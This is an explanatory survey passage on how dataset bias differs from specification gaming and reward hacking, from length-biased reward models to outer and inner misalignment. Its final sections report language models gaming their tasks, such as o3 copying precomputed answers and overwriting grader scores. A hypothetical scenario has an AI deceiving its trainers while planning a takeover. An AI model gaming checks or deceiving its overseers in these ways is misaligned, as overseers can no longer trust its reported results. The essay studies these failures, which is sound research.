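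The makers of a language model can rarely write down a formula for a good answer, so they often ask people, called annotators, to compare pairs of answers. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers to predict which ones people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score higher. In this last stage, the language model is the policy and the reward model's score is its objective.

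When training has so many stages, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. One explanation is that most of the training questions were harmless, so an informative answer was nearly always the right one. If so, the sample was skewed and the failure is also a case of goal misgeneralisation.

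The other explanation is that annotators would have preferred the advice, because their instructions during training put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. In that case the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that annotators had disagreed about such answers and the rewards were noisy, so Shah and colleagues leave the question open. Both explanations might also be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can be trained on an imperfect goal and also generalise badly.

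### How length becomes a reward

A skewed sample can lead to a gamed objective. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of answers, choosing the more complete answer in each pair, or choosing at random if neither is more complete. They ignore length, but more complete answers are often longer.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
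| The more complete answer is longer | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| The more complete answer is shorter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both are equally complete | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

A reward model that recognised completeness would correctly predict all 600 choices in the first two rows and about half of the other 400, so it would be right about 800 times. One that only measured length would be right 700 times. But length is much easier to detect, and networks often rely on an easily available feature more than its accuracy justifies. To keep the example simple, suppose this reward model learns only length.

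Reward models usually learn from the Bradley–Terry formula. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

To predict that the longer answer wins 70% of the time, the model must score it about 0.85 higher. Suppose the longer answer in a pair typically has 100 extra words, and the model learns to add 0.85 for every 100 words.

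Now the makers train the policy to raise its score. It adds 300 words of repetition to a 200-word answer. The score rises by about 2.55, and according to the formula, people should prefer the padded answer 93% of the time. But the repetition doesn't make the answer any more complete, so these annotators would choose the padded one only 50% of the time.

The first step, in which the reward model learns to favour length, is dataset bias. The longer answer won in 70% of the training pairs, but it would win only half the time if the extra length were just padding, so the reward model makes mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on. The last step is gaming, because the policy does exactly what its training rewards and gets a high score without writing the better answers its makers wanted.

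Training the policy against the reward model matters as much as the skew in the data, because it can turn a modest bias in the reward model into a large one in use. If the makers only used the reward model to compare new answers of the same kind as before, it would still be right 70% of the time. But training the policy against it produces padded answers that were missing from the original sample, just as the tree-chopping agent produced the bare forest it had never seen.

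If the annotators in this example actually liked padding, the reward model would be predicting their preferences correctly, and collecting more comparisons from the same people would only confirm that they prefer longer answers. The mistake would then be using those preferences as a measure of quality, so calling the data skewed would be misleading.

### Early evidence on length and overoptimisation

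Researchers noticed this problem in language models several years ago. In *A Long Way to Go* (2024), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that much of the improvement in reward during this kind of training came from longer answers. This is evidence for the whole chain because it covers both what the policy did and what the reward model had learned.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), studied the last step under controlled conditions. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation. The models in both studies are old, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of how current systems behave.

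Developers usually try to limit the effect by penalising the policy for moving too far from the model it started as. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL measures how differently the policy and the starting model choose their words, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the example, adding 300 words of padding pays if it raises the penalty by less than 2.55. A large β discourages the padding, but it also discourages useful changes that move the policy equally far, because the penalty takes no account of whether a change is an improvement.

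### PRISM and shortcuts in reward models

Some researchers now treat this kind of reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) argue for this view in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* and propose a training method, PRISM, aimed at several cues at once, including length, tone and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them). Earlier methods generally dealt with one cue at a time.

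PRISM first measures the cues. Simple programs count an answer's characters and the variety of its words, and another language model rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. During training, PRISM adds a penalty based on

Σ (correlation between the reward and cue j)²

where the sum runs over all the cues. If the reward has a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.2 with sycophancy, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Reducing the first correlation to 0.1 brings the sum down to 0.05. PRISM also puts slightly more emphasis on pairs whose answers have similar cues, since the cues cannot explain why people preferred one of them.

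One of the qualities PRISM measures is helpfulness, which is odd to treat as a shortcut. Length poses the same problem, less obviously. In the invented example, longer answers were more complete on average, so even a perfect judge of completeness would give scores that correlated with length. Forcing that correlation to zero could remove some of what people wanted the reward model to learn.

Ye and colleagues tested PRISM on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs on which a reward model should score the better answer higher. PRISM averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an earlier model built on the same language model and 87.0% for the best competing model they tested. On RM-Bench, which contains subtle differences in content and style, PRISM also had the highest average, at 71.0% compared with 70.1% for the next best model.

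The results are weaker where shortcuts matter most. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, for which surface features are a poor guide, PRISM got 46.9% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, while another model got 53.0%. The models were also trained on different data, so these comparisons cannot show how much of any difference comes from the method.

Ye and colleagues also used their reward models to improve a language model. In one test, the language model wrote eight answers and the reward model picked one. In another, they used the reward model's choices as training data. They report that answers produced with PRISM won more comparisons and were of moderate length. They also found almost no correlation between PRISM's scores and length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. This suggests that a reward model that relies less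 on shortcuts can reduce padding in the language model's answers, although choosing among eight answers is mild optimisation compared with long training against a score.

### Finding the shortcut during training

A correlation between length and reward doesn't show that length caused the reward. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests for causation more directly by using rules to change the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of the preferred answer in a pair while trying to preserve its content. If the score changes a lot, the reward model was probably responding to those surface features.

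Suppose a model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2, a margin of 0.8. After an edit that removes only decorative formatting, the preferred answer scores 1.0. The margin falls by 1.0 to −0.2, so the model now scores the wrong answer higher. In another pair, the same edit reduces the margin only from 0.8 to 0.7.

DynaCF turns these changes into a sensitivity score s, with an extra penalty when the preference flips, and gives each pair the weight

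w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The first pair therefore gets the minimum weight of 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, so the reward model learns much less from the pair whose margin depended on formatting. DynaCF repeats the measurement throughout training, so a pair's weight can change as the model changes.

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 as reward models and tested them on RM-Bench. For the smaller one, they also tried measuring the sensitivity just once, before training.

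| Reward model | Training method | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sensitivity measured only before training | 88.7% | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

This is a cleaner comparison than PRISM's, because the ordinary and DynaCF versions of each model learned from the same collection of preferences. The gain is largest on the hard pairs and almost absent on the easy ones, as expected if the method reduces reliance on surface cues. Even so, the smaller model only reached chance accuracy on the hard pairs. The edits may sometimes remove useful content, and DynaCF edits only the preferred answers, so it can miss cues in the rejected ones. Liu and colleagues also did not train a policy against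 the reward models, so it is unknown whether a policy would find some other way to raise its score.

The early measurements made the results worse because, before training, the model has not yet learned which answers to prefer, so its reaction to an edit is a poor guide to the shortcuts it will later use. More frequent measurements of this sensitivity gave steadily better results. A long, neatly formatted answer may teach one reward model a shortcut and do no harm to another, so inspecting the preference data alone cannot identify all the pairs that will cause trouble.

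## Where the line has been drawn, and how each proposal fares

A padded answer results partly from skewed comparisons and partly from a policy trained to raise its score. People who want a single label for such a failure can use one of four tests: how the system learned, how it scores when it fails, what would fix the failure, or whether the system found a misleading pattern or created one. The tests agree on the tank network and the circling boat but disagree on many other cases.

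### How the system learned

The simplest rule calls a failure dataset bias if the system was trained on a fixed set of examples, and gaming the objective if it was trained by reward or evolutionary search. The rule has some appeal, because a classifier's makers have to collect examples and an agent's makers have to choose a reward.

CoinRun is a counterexample. The agent learned by reinforcement and its reward was correct, but the coin's position was skewed in the training levels. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes an older case, in which the Soviet Union trained dogs to attack German tanks during the Second World War. The programme failed, partly because the dogs had practised on Soviet tanks and sought those out instead, recognising either the smell of the fuel or the fuel canisters. Trainers usually teach dogs with rewards, not labelled examples, but the mistake here was the choice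 of training tanks.

The rule also fails in the other direction. CycleGAN learned from fixed collections of photographs and maps, yet it achieved a low loss by hiding details in the maps. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a general reason to expect such cases. An image classifier is trained to misclassify as few images as possible in its training set, which is only a proxy for classifying any image correctly. Language models learn to predict the next word, which is a proxy for responding sensibly to any text. The objectives of systems that learn from examples can therefore be wrong too.

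In June 2015, Google Photos labelled some photographs of Black people as gorillas. Google did not explain how this happened, and Branwen suggests two possible causes. The training pictures may have contained too few Black faces, or the loss function may have penalised this mistake the same as any other.

An example with invented numbers shows how the loss function could be at fault. Suppose a network gives a blurred photograph a 45% chance of showing a gorilla, 40% a person and 15% something else. If every mistake carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.55 for answering "gorilla" and 0.60 for answering "person", so "gorilla" is the better answer. If the penalty for calling a person a gorilla is 100, the expected penalty for "gorilla" rises to 40.15 and "person" is far better. Training on more varied photographs would make the network unsure less often, but the loss function would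 still penalise this mistake no more than calling a cat a dog.

People who collect examples of gaming don't follow the rule either. According to Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018), Victoria Krakovna's list of such examples includes the classifier that took rulers as a sign of skin cancer, even though that classifier learned from labelled photographs.

### The score at the point of failure

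Another test is to check how the system scores on its objective when it does the wrong thing. A high score suggests gaming, while a low one suggests that the system learned something that only worked in training.

Richard Ngo sets out a version of this test for agents in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. Suppose an agent earns a high reward in training and then moves to a new environment without further training. It may do what its makers want, behave incompetently (a loss of ability), or competently do something unwanted. Ngo calls the third outcome outer misalignment if the original reward function would give the behaviour a high score, and inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralisation, if it would give it a low score.

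This test classifies the clear cases sensibly. The hospital rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% when the hospitals change, whereas the boat gains points by circling. The test also classifies CoinRun better than a criterion based on training method does, since an agent that runs past the moved coin earns nothing.

However, people have to agree on when the system failed. The hospital rule ignored the lungs from the start, when its accuracy was still 90%. If its makers count that as the failure, the rule failed while its score was high, so it was gaming. If they count only wrong diagnoses, it failed later, when its score was low. Wrong diagnoses seem the more natural choice for a diagnostic tool, but the evolved radio has no such default, because an engineer may or may not care how the circuit produces its signal.

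A system can also interfere with the score itself. Boing Boing quotes an entry from Krakovna's list about GenProg, an evolutionary program for fixing bugs. The evaluation compared a program's output with correct output stored in a text file. GenProg learned to delete the file and have the program output nothing. An empty output would presumably have scored badly against the original file.

Ngo puts such tampering in its own category because neither "outer" nor "inner" seems right to him. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every objective is physically stored somewhere, such as on a computer or in a person's head, so an agent acting in the real world may be able to change it. A traffic system could earn a high reward by giving useful directions, or by nudging its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. By the definitions used here, GenProg was gaming, because training raised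 the score that the computer actually calculated.

A harder problem arises when the new situation is so different that the score is unclear. Ngo concedes that there may be many reasonable ways to extend a reward to a very different environment, even when people do the scoring.

### One scenario told twice

Rohin Shah, first author of the 2022 study of goal misgeneralisation, showed how much trouble this causes by giving a two-scenario quiz to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers.

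In one example, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each request and merge it if it is useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. The programmers' judgements are always correct during training. Once in use, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that add useless print statements.

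The other scenario is the same, except that it also describes what happened inside the system. In this scenario, the system noticed that it was being trained and wrote useful code to trick the programmers while already planning to take over the world.

Most of the researchers called the shorter version outer misalignment, and almost all called the longer version inner misalignment. But the longer version only adds information, so if it is clearly inner misalignment, the shorter one must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous. The quiz was informal, and people changed their minds quickly when they discussed it, so it is better evidence of first reactions than of considered views.

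Shah considers several definitions that might give consistent answers. One compares three objectives: the one the designers wanted, the one they used to build the system, and the one that best describes its behaviour. Outer misalignment is then a gap between the first and the second, and inner misalignment is a gap between the second and the third.

To apply this to the farms, we have to know whether the designers' objective was how useful a programmer judges a change to be or how likely a programmer is to merge it. Both fit every reward given in training. On the farms, the useless changes would score badly on usefulness and very well on merging, so the label depends on which objective we choose, and the scenario doesn't give us enough information to choose between them. CoinRun doesn't have this problem, because a program calculates the reward and everyone agrees what it would be in a new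 level.

Another definition considers only the feedback given in training. A failure is outer misalignment if some of that feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if it was all good but the system generalised badly. But it is hard to decide what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good code, both versions are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding good code only when the system wrote it for good reasons, the longer version becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded code that the system wrote to deceive them. The shorter version is then ambiguous, because it doesn't include the system's reasons.

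One reply to Shah objected that it makes little sense to classify a model's failures by hypothetical rewards. We can often find out what reward we would have given in a new situation by running the reward function or asking the labellers, but a reward that nobody gave in training cannot have shaped the model. Shah agreed with the objection.

This is a good objection to the score test as an account of causes. The CoinRun agent would have earned nothing by running past a moved coin, but that did not teach it to run to the right. The hypothetical score still helps predict what further training would do. Because running past the coin earns nothing, training on levels with a moved coin should discourage it, and did. More practice at the same table would not discourage the Lego arm from flipping the block, since flipping is rewarded every time.

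Another reply defended the terms "outer" and "inner" misalignment for systems that are rewarded only for their visible behaviour. On this view both versions are inner misalignment, because the system was never rewarded for doing something the programmers didn't want. Shah answered that most real failures are mixtures, and asked how many pieces of bad feedback it would take to make a failure outer instead of inner. He thinks the boat race and CoinRun are clear cases but advises against forcing every failure into one of the two categories.

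### Rewards, data and the learner

Ngo also offers a definition that does not rely on hypothetical rewards. Once a system has stopped learning, its behaviour in a new situation depends on the rewards it received in training and on how it generalises from them, which Ngo attributes to its inductive biases. He classifies a failure by whether the rewards or the inductive biases mainly caused it.

The training rewards and the learner's own tendencies both affect everything the system does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer misalignment if correcting a few training examples would make a big difference, and clearly inner misalignment if the learner tends so strongly to misbehave that changing the rewards hardly helps.

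The Lego arm fits this definition well, because correcting the reward for flipping would have removed the reason to flip. CoinRun fits less well, because reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin were practically the same event in all 100,000 training levels, so changing the reward for one also changed the reward for the other. Correcting the agent's behaviour required different levels rather than different rewards. That would make CoinRun a case of inner misalignment, but it seems odd to blame the learner's inductive biases when people had put the coin in the same place every time.

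Ngo names two causes, and the choice of training situations doesn't clearly belong to either. Geirhos and colleagues count the training data as part of the inductive bias, while a participant in the discussion of Shah's quiz grouped it with the reward. Anyone who wants to separate dataset bias from gaming has to treat the data as a third cause.

Ngo then defines misalignment by what a system has learned to value. He treats a goal as something inside the network that represents a feature of an outcome and correlates strongly with the network's estimate of how good that outcome is. By this definition, a system that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Applying it would use the extra information in Shah's longer scenario, but may be hard. In CoinRun, the critic seemed to value the end of the level, yet the agent ran past that point once the wall no longer stopped it, so the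 critic's estimates were a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

For systems that keep learning after deployment, Ngo asks how quickly new rewards can change their goals. If better rewards would soon have corrected the system, he attributes the misbehaviour to the rewards. He doesn't draw a sharp line between a system that needs 10 training steps to change and one that needs 100,000.

### Whether representative data would cure it

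A more practical test is to call a failure dataset bias if it would disappear when the training data matched the world, and gaming if it would not. The test follows from Branwen's argument that no amount of representative data can fix a wrong reward function.

The test counts against the suggestion that the boat circled because OpenAI had an unlucky sample of racecourses. Suppose the boat had trained on ten courses, only one of which had a lagoon where circling earned more points than racing. An agent that raced on nine courses and circled on the tenth would outscore one that raced on all ten. More varied courses might make the circling rarer, but they would not remove the reason for it, so the boat was gaming its score.

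But representative data does not always fix the problem. A representative sample of bird photographs would still push a network toward classifying birds by the background, and Kirichenko and colleagues repaired their network with a balanced set that was less representative of the world. By this test the failure was not dataset bias, even though changing the data helped.

The test works less well when the objective comes from data. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on human judgements to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, so that the person judging thought it was grasping the object. More judgements from the same camera would have rewarded the same trick, but a second camera would probably have exposed it. Adding a camera improves both the data that people judge from and the reward, because the reward comes from their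 judgements.

Padded answers raise the same difficulty, because better data can fix gaming when the score is learned from data. If annotators compared plenty of padded answers with shorter ones of equal quality, the reward model could learn that padding adds nothing, and padding would earn the policy less reward. Krakovna and colleagues also say that further feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a reward model.

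### Skewed data as a wrong specification

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" in a broad sense that includes the training environment. Under that definition, a skewed dataset is a misspecified task, and the line between dataset bias and gaming separates two parts of the same mistake.

Some simple algebra supports this view. Let P_train(x) be the share of training examples of kind x, P_use(x) the share in the place of use, and ℓ(x) the system's average penalty on such examples. Training lowers Σ P_train(x) ℓ(x), but the makers care about

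Σ P_use(x) ℓ(x) = Σ P_train(x) × [P_use(x) / P_train(x)] × ℓ(x)

The two sides are equal if every kind of example appears in training. Multiplying each penalty by the ratio in square brackets therefore changes the average just as collecting a representative sample would.

In the two-hospital example, 900 patients fit the pattern: 450 ill patients at A and 450 healthy ones at B. The other 100 are exceptions, 50 at each hospital. If all four groups will be equally common in use, each should count as 250 patients. The penalties for the 900 are multiplied by 250/450, or about 0.56, and the penalties for the exceptions by 250/50, or 5. The hospital rule gets all 100 exceptions wrong, which now counts as 500 mistakes out of 1,000. The lung rule is wrong about 15% of each group, which counts as 150. Without a single new X-ray, the lung rule becomes the better choice, so one can fairly describe the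 original failure as a wrong set of penalties. (In practice, a network may memorise the exceptions instead of learning to read lungs.)

The equivalence breaks down when the exceptions never appear in training, because P_train(x) is then zero. No change in the penalties would have helped the legendary tank network, since it had no photographs of tanks in the sun or empty forest under cloud. The Lego arm, by contrast, had plenty of experience of flipping the block, but reweighting its attempts would not have made flipping score badly.

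The broad definition is useful because it recognises that people choose both the data and the reward, and that either choice can be wrong. But it groups together cases that need very different fixes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They blame incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. If a more realistic simulator would have prevented the sliding without a change to the reward, the mistake was in the training environment, as in CoinRun.

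### Finding a pattern or creating one

The hospital rule relies on an existing link between hospitals and illness and doesn't move any patients. The Lego arm raises the block's bottom face by turning the block over. This suggests that a biased system relies on a misleading correlation, while a gaming system acts to produce a high score.

Goodhart's law makes the distinction clearer. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways a metric can diverge from the goal it stands for.

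Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a metric equals the goal plus random error, and the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. A candidate that scores 4 on the metric will then have a goal value of 2 on average, because half of its score is typically error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This seems the easiest variant to deal with, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score.

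Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme values of the metric lie outside the range where people observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose an answer of w hundred words is worth 10w − w². A 100-word answer is worth 9 and a 200-word answer is worth 16, so someone who had seen only these lengths might conclude that each extra hundred words adds 7. A 1,000-word answer would then be worth 72, but it is actually worth 0. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to prediction outside the sample, which makes it the variant closest to dataset bias.

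Both of these can happen when someone only selects from what already exists, whereas causal Goodhart requires an intervention. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the metric without improving their learning. The intervention can also change something that lies between the goal and the metric. Length, for instance, linked completeness to the score until the policy began to pad its answers.

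Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The boat is in much the same position as the breeders, since it earned its reward in a way its makers had not considered.

The evolved classifier that inferred labels from storage timing is a good test of the causal distinction, although Branwen's only source for the story is an online comment. Krakovna's list of gaming examples also includes it.

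If the story is true, the link between an image's location on the drive and its label existed before the program did, perhaps because somebody had saved the images one class at a time. The program measured the delay but didn't move any files, so by the causal test this is dataset bias, or more precisely label leakage. The trick should fail if the images are copied to another drive in random order. A program that rearranged the files to make them easier to sort would be a better example of gaming.

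The original program ignored the picture and used information from outside it, but that doesn't seem enough to call it gaming rather than dataset bias. The pneumonia network also used information that had nothing to do with the lungs. The main difference is that its clues were visible in the image, which matters for finding the problem.

The causal test also has counterexamples. The tree-chopping agent changed its environment by cutting down nearly all the trees, after which chopping quickly no longer brought a high reward. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of causal Goodhart, in which someone uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. But the tree-chopping agent's reward was correct and fell when the agent failed, so this was not gaming. A system that games its objective must raise its score as well as act on the world.

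Acting isn't always necessary either. A reward model that picks the best of eight answers doesn't change any of them. If it prefers long answers, it can still pick a padded one and give it a high score.

### The case for a single phenomenon

Some researchers put less weight on the distinction because they see the same thing happening in all these cases. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning. Their example is a program that was supposed to play Tetris but paused the game so that it would never lose. They write that reward functions often contain unexpected shortcuts.

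They find the same pattern in animals and schools. Rats in one experiment seemed to tell the colours of a maze apart, even though rats see colour poorly. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. A pupil who memorises a history book can likewise do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject.

The best-known animal case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' facial expressions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the term "Clever Hans" behaviour for a machine learning system's reliance on a shortcut.

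Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, put a skewed dataset and a gamed score side by side. They used a method that divides a system's output f(x) among the pixels of its input, so that the pixels' relevance scores R_p add up to the output:

Σ R_p = f(x)

Colouring the pixels by their scores gives a heatmap of what the system relied on.

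One system was a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It was good at recognising horses, but for some pictures the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The classifier could no longer recognise the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari.

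The other system was a neural network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch. A real pinball machine would stop the game after a few strong nudges, but the video game did not.

Seeing these as one phenomenon explains why good scores were no protection in either case. Each system scored well by an easier method than the one people intended, and ordinary test results did not reveal the difference. The same method of inspection helped to uncover both problems. The researchers then had a computer group the heatmaps, which exposed a problem they had missed when inspecting them by hand. A neural network trained on the same photographs correctly relied on the horse and rider, but it recognised aeroplanes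 partly by the padding added to make the pictures square.

But using a single name obscures important differences. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on data like the training data and fails on different data. The horse classifier fits this definition, but the Tetris program doesn't. Pausing fails to play Tetris even in the game the program trained on, and it would avoid losing equally well in any other game of Tetris with a pause button. A definition that covers both would have to be something like "scoring well without doing the intended task", which is almost the definition of specification gaming.

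The differences reappear when Geirhos and colleagues discuss agents. They describe both reward functions with loopholes and robots that work in simulation but not in reality because they have adapted to details of the simulator. Varying the simulation's colours, textures and lighting helps a lot with the second problem but would do nothing to stop a program from pausing Tetris. Lapuschkin and colleagues also use different names for their three discoveries, calling the tag a dataset artefact, the nudging a game loophole and the padding a training artefact.

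The pinball agent, which Branwen calls a "borderline" case, shows that the label can depend on what the game is for. If the makers want an agent that plays the video game properly, nudging is gaming, and more practice would only reinforce it. If the video game is a stand-in for a real table, the simulation is unrepresentative, and a realistic limit on nudging would fix the problem.

### The tests compared

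The table applies each test to cases from this and earlier sections. The training method disagrees with the other tests most often, so it is the least useful guide. The score and the data cure usually agree, because a low score at the point of failure means that training on similar situations would discourage the behaviour. They disagree when the score itself is learned from data, as with padded answers, and when new test conditions expose a fault that the old score did not reflect, as they would for the radio. None of the tests covers whether the system could represent what its makers wanted, though the line could also be drawn there.

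| Case | Training method | Score at failure | Would representative data cure it? | Found or created the pattern? | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital rule | Bias | Bias | Bias | Bias | None |
| Horse classifier | Bias | Bias | Bias | Bias | None |
| Circling boat | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming | None |
| CycleGAN | Bias | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming | Training method |
| CoinRun | Gaming | Bias | Bias | Bias | Training method |
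| Classifier that used storage timing | Gaming | Bias | Bias | Bias | Training method |
| Evolved radio, if any oscillating output will do | Gaming | Bias | Bias | Bias | Training method |
| Evolved radio, if the circuit must generate its own signal | Gaming | Gaming | Bias | Bias | Evenly split |
| Tree-chopping agent | Gaming | Bias | Bias | Gaming | Evenly split |
| Pinball agent, if the video game is the task | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming | None |
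| Pinball agent, if a real table is the task | Gaming | Bias | Bias | Gaming | Evenly split |
| Policy that pads its answers | Gaming | Gaming | Bias | Gaming | Data cure |

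## Language models that cheat on tasks they appear to understand

Another way to distinguish dataset bias from misbehaviour is to ask whether the system could represent the intended task, meaning that something inside it carries information about the task and can affect what it does. By this criterion, a system misbehaves only if it has that information and departs from the task anyway.

The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals would not count as misbehaving. It learned to turn pixels into a probability, and nothing in its training indicated that its makers cared about lungs and not hospitals. A language model gets its task in words, and it has learned about what people want from programmers, researchers and exam candidates from a vast amount of text. If a user asks it for a faster program and it tampers with the timer instead, the behaviour is harder to attribute to ignorance of what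 the user wanted.

Some people call both problems reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, includes the pneumonia network because one measure stood in for another. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, thinks the system's knowledge makes a difference. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the program in the boat race had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not know that it was gaming its score. Modern language models, however, can describe which behaviours their developers don't want, and why.

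### METR's tests of o3

METR gives models long programming and research tasks in a computer environment and scores many of the results automatically. It had tested the tasks on people and models beforehand to check that the instructions were clear. In 2025, it found that recent models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores. Its main example was OpenAI's o3. In one run, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it as its own. In others, it interfered with the comparison between its answer and the correct one, or replaced the scoring program's verdict with a perfect score.

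How often this happened depended heavily on the tasks. METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a general collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, where *Every Model Cheats* (2026) puts the rate at over 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

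METR then asked o3 whether its plan or actions matched the user's intention. When o3 had planned to return the precomputed answer, it replied "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably replied that its approach was what the user wanted. METR thinks models may treat some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

People who did the same tasks had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and they used them on rare occasions.

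Two of METR's tasks show how hard the criterion can be to apply. In the first, models often assumed that the answers to some programming problems were stored where they could read them and wrote code to fetch them, but no answers were stored. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because they looked like a habit learned in training, but acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating. The second task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its results because it couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule to score higher or had forgotten it, since they would submit the same program in both cases.

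### Two studies from May 2026

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested a wider range of tasks in eight settings they built, five of which involve no programming. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one of the files describing the model's tasks is empty, and the checker accepts any answer in the right format. In a third, a customer-service model is told to give every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers measure how much more often it omits the link when the customer is angry. In the programming settings, one test requires a wrong answer, so no correct program can pass every test.

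Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least.

They also compared four pairs of related models. One model in each pair had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, largely on mathematics and programming problems. In all four pairs, that model gamed between 32% and 170% more often than the other. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 43% in non-programming settings and by 301% in programming settings. An increase of 301% would turn a rate of 5% into about 20%.

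Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine whether the extra training had rewarded similar exploits or whether practice in reasoning by itself increased gaming. Greater ability may also explain some of the increase, because the less trained models sometimes made too little progress on a task to game it.

All six models tested at both low and high reasoning settings gamed their tasks more often at the high setting, where they reason more before answering, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. These results suggest that a lack of thought before answering does not explain the gaming.

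The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses tasks that can be solved honestly. In one, a model must search a large log for certain entries, but a file meant only for the grader already lists them. In another, it must train a classifier and report the classifier's performance, but the automatic checker only checks that there are numbers in the right places. The benchmark covers 13 models, eight of which are shown here. Each task has a harder version that takes more work to solve honestly but offers the same exploits.

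| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the harder tasks more often than the standard ones, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually. Successful honest runs typically took 12 steps on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, so the models exploited tasks more when solving them honestly took more work.

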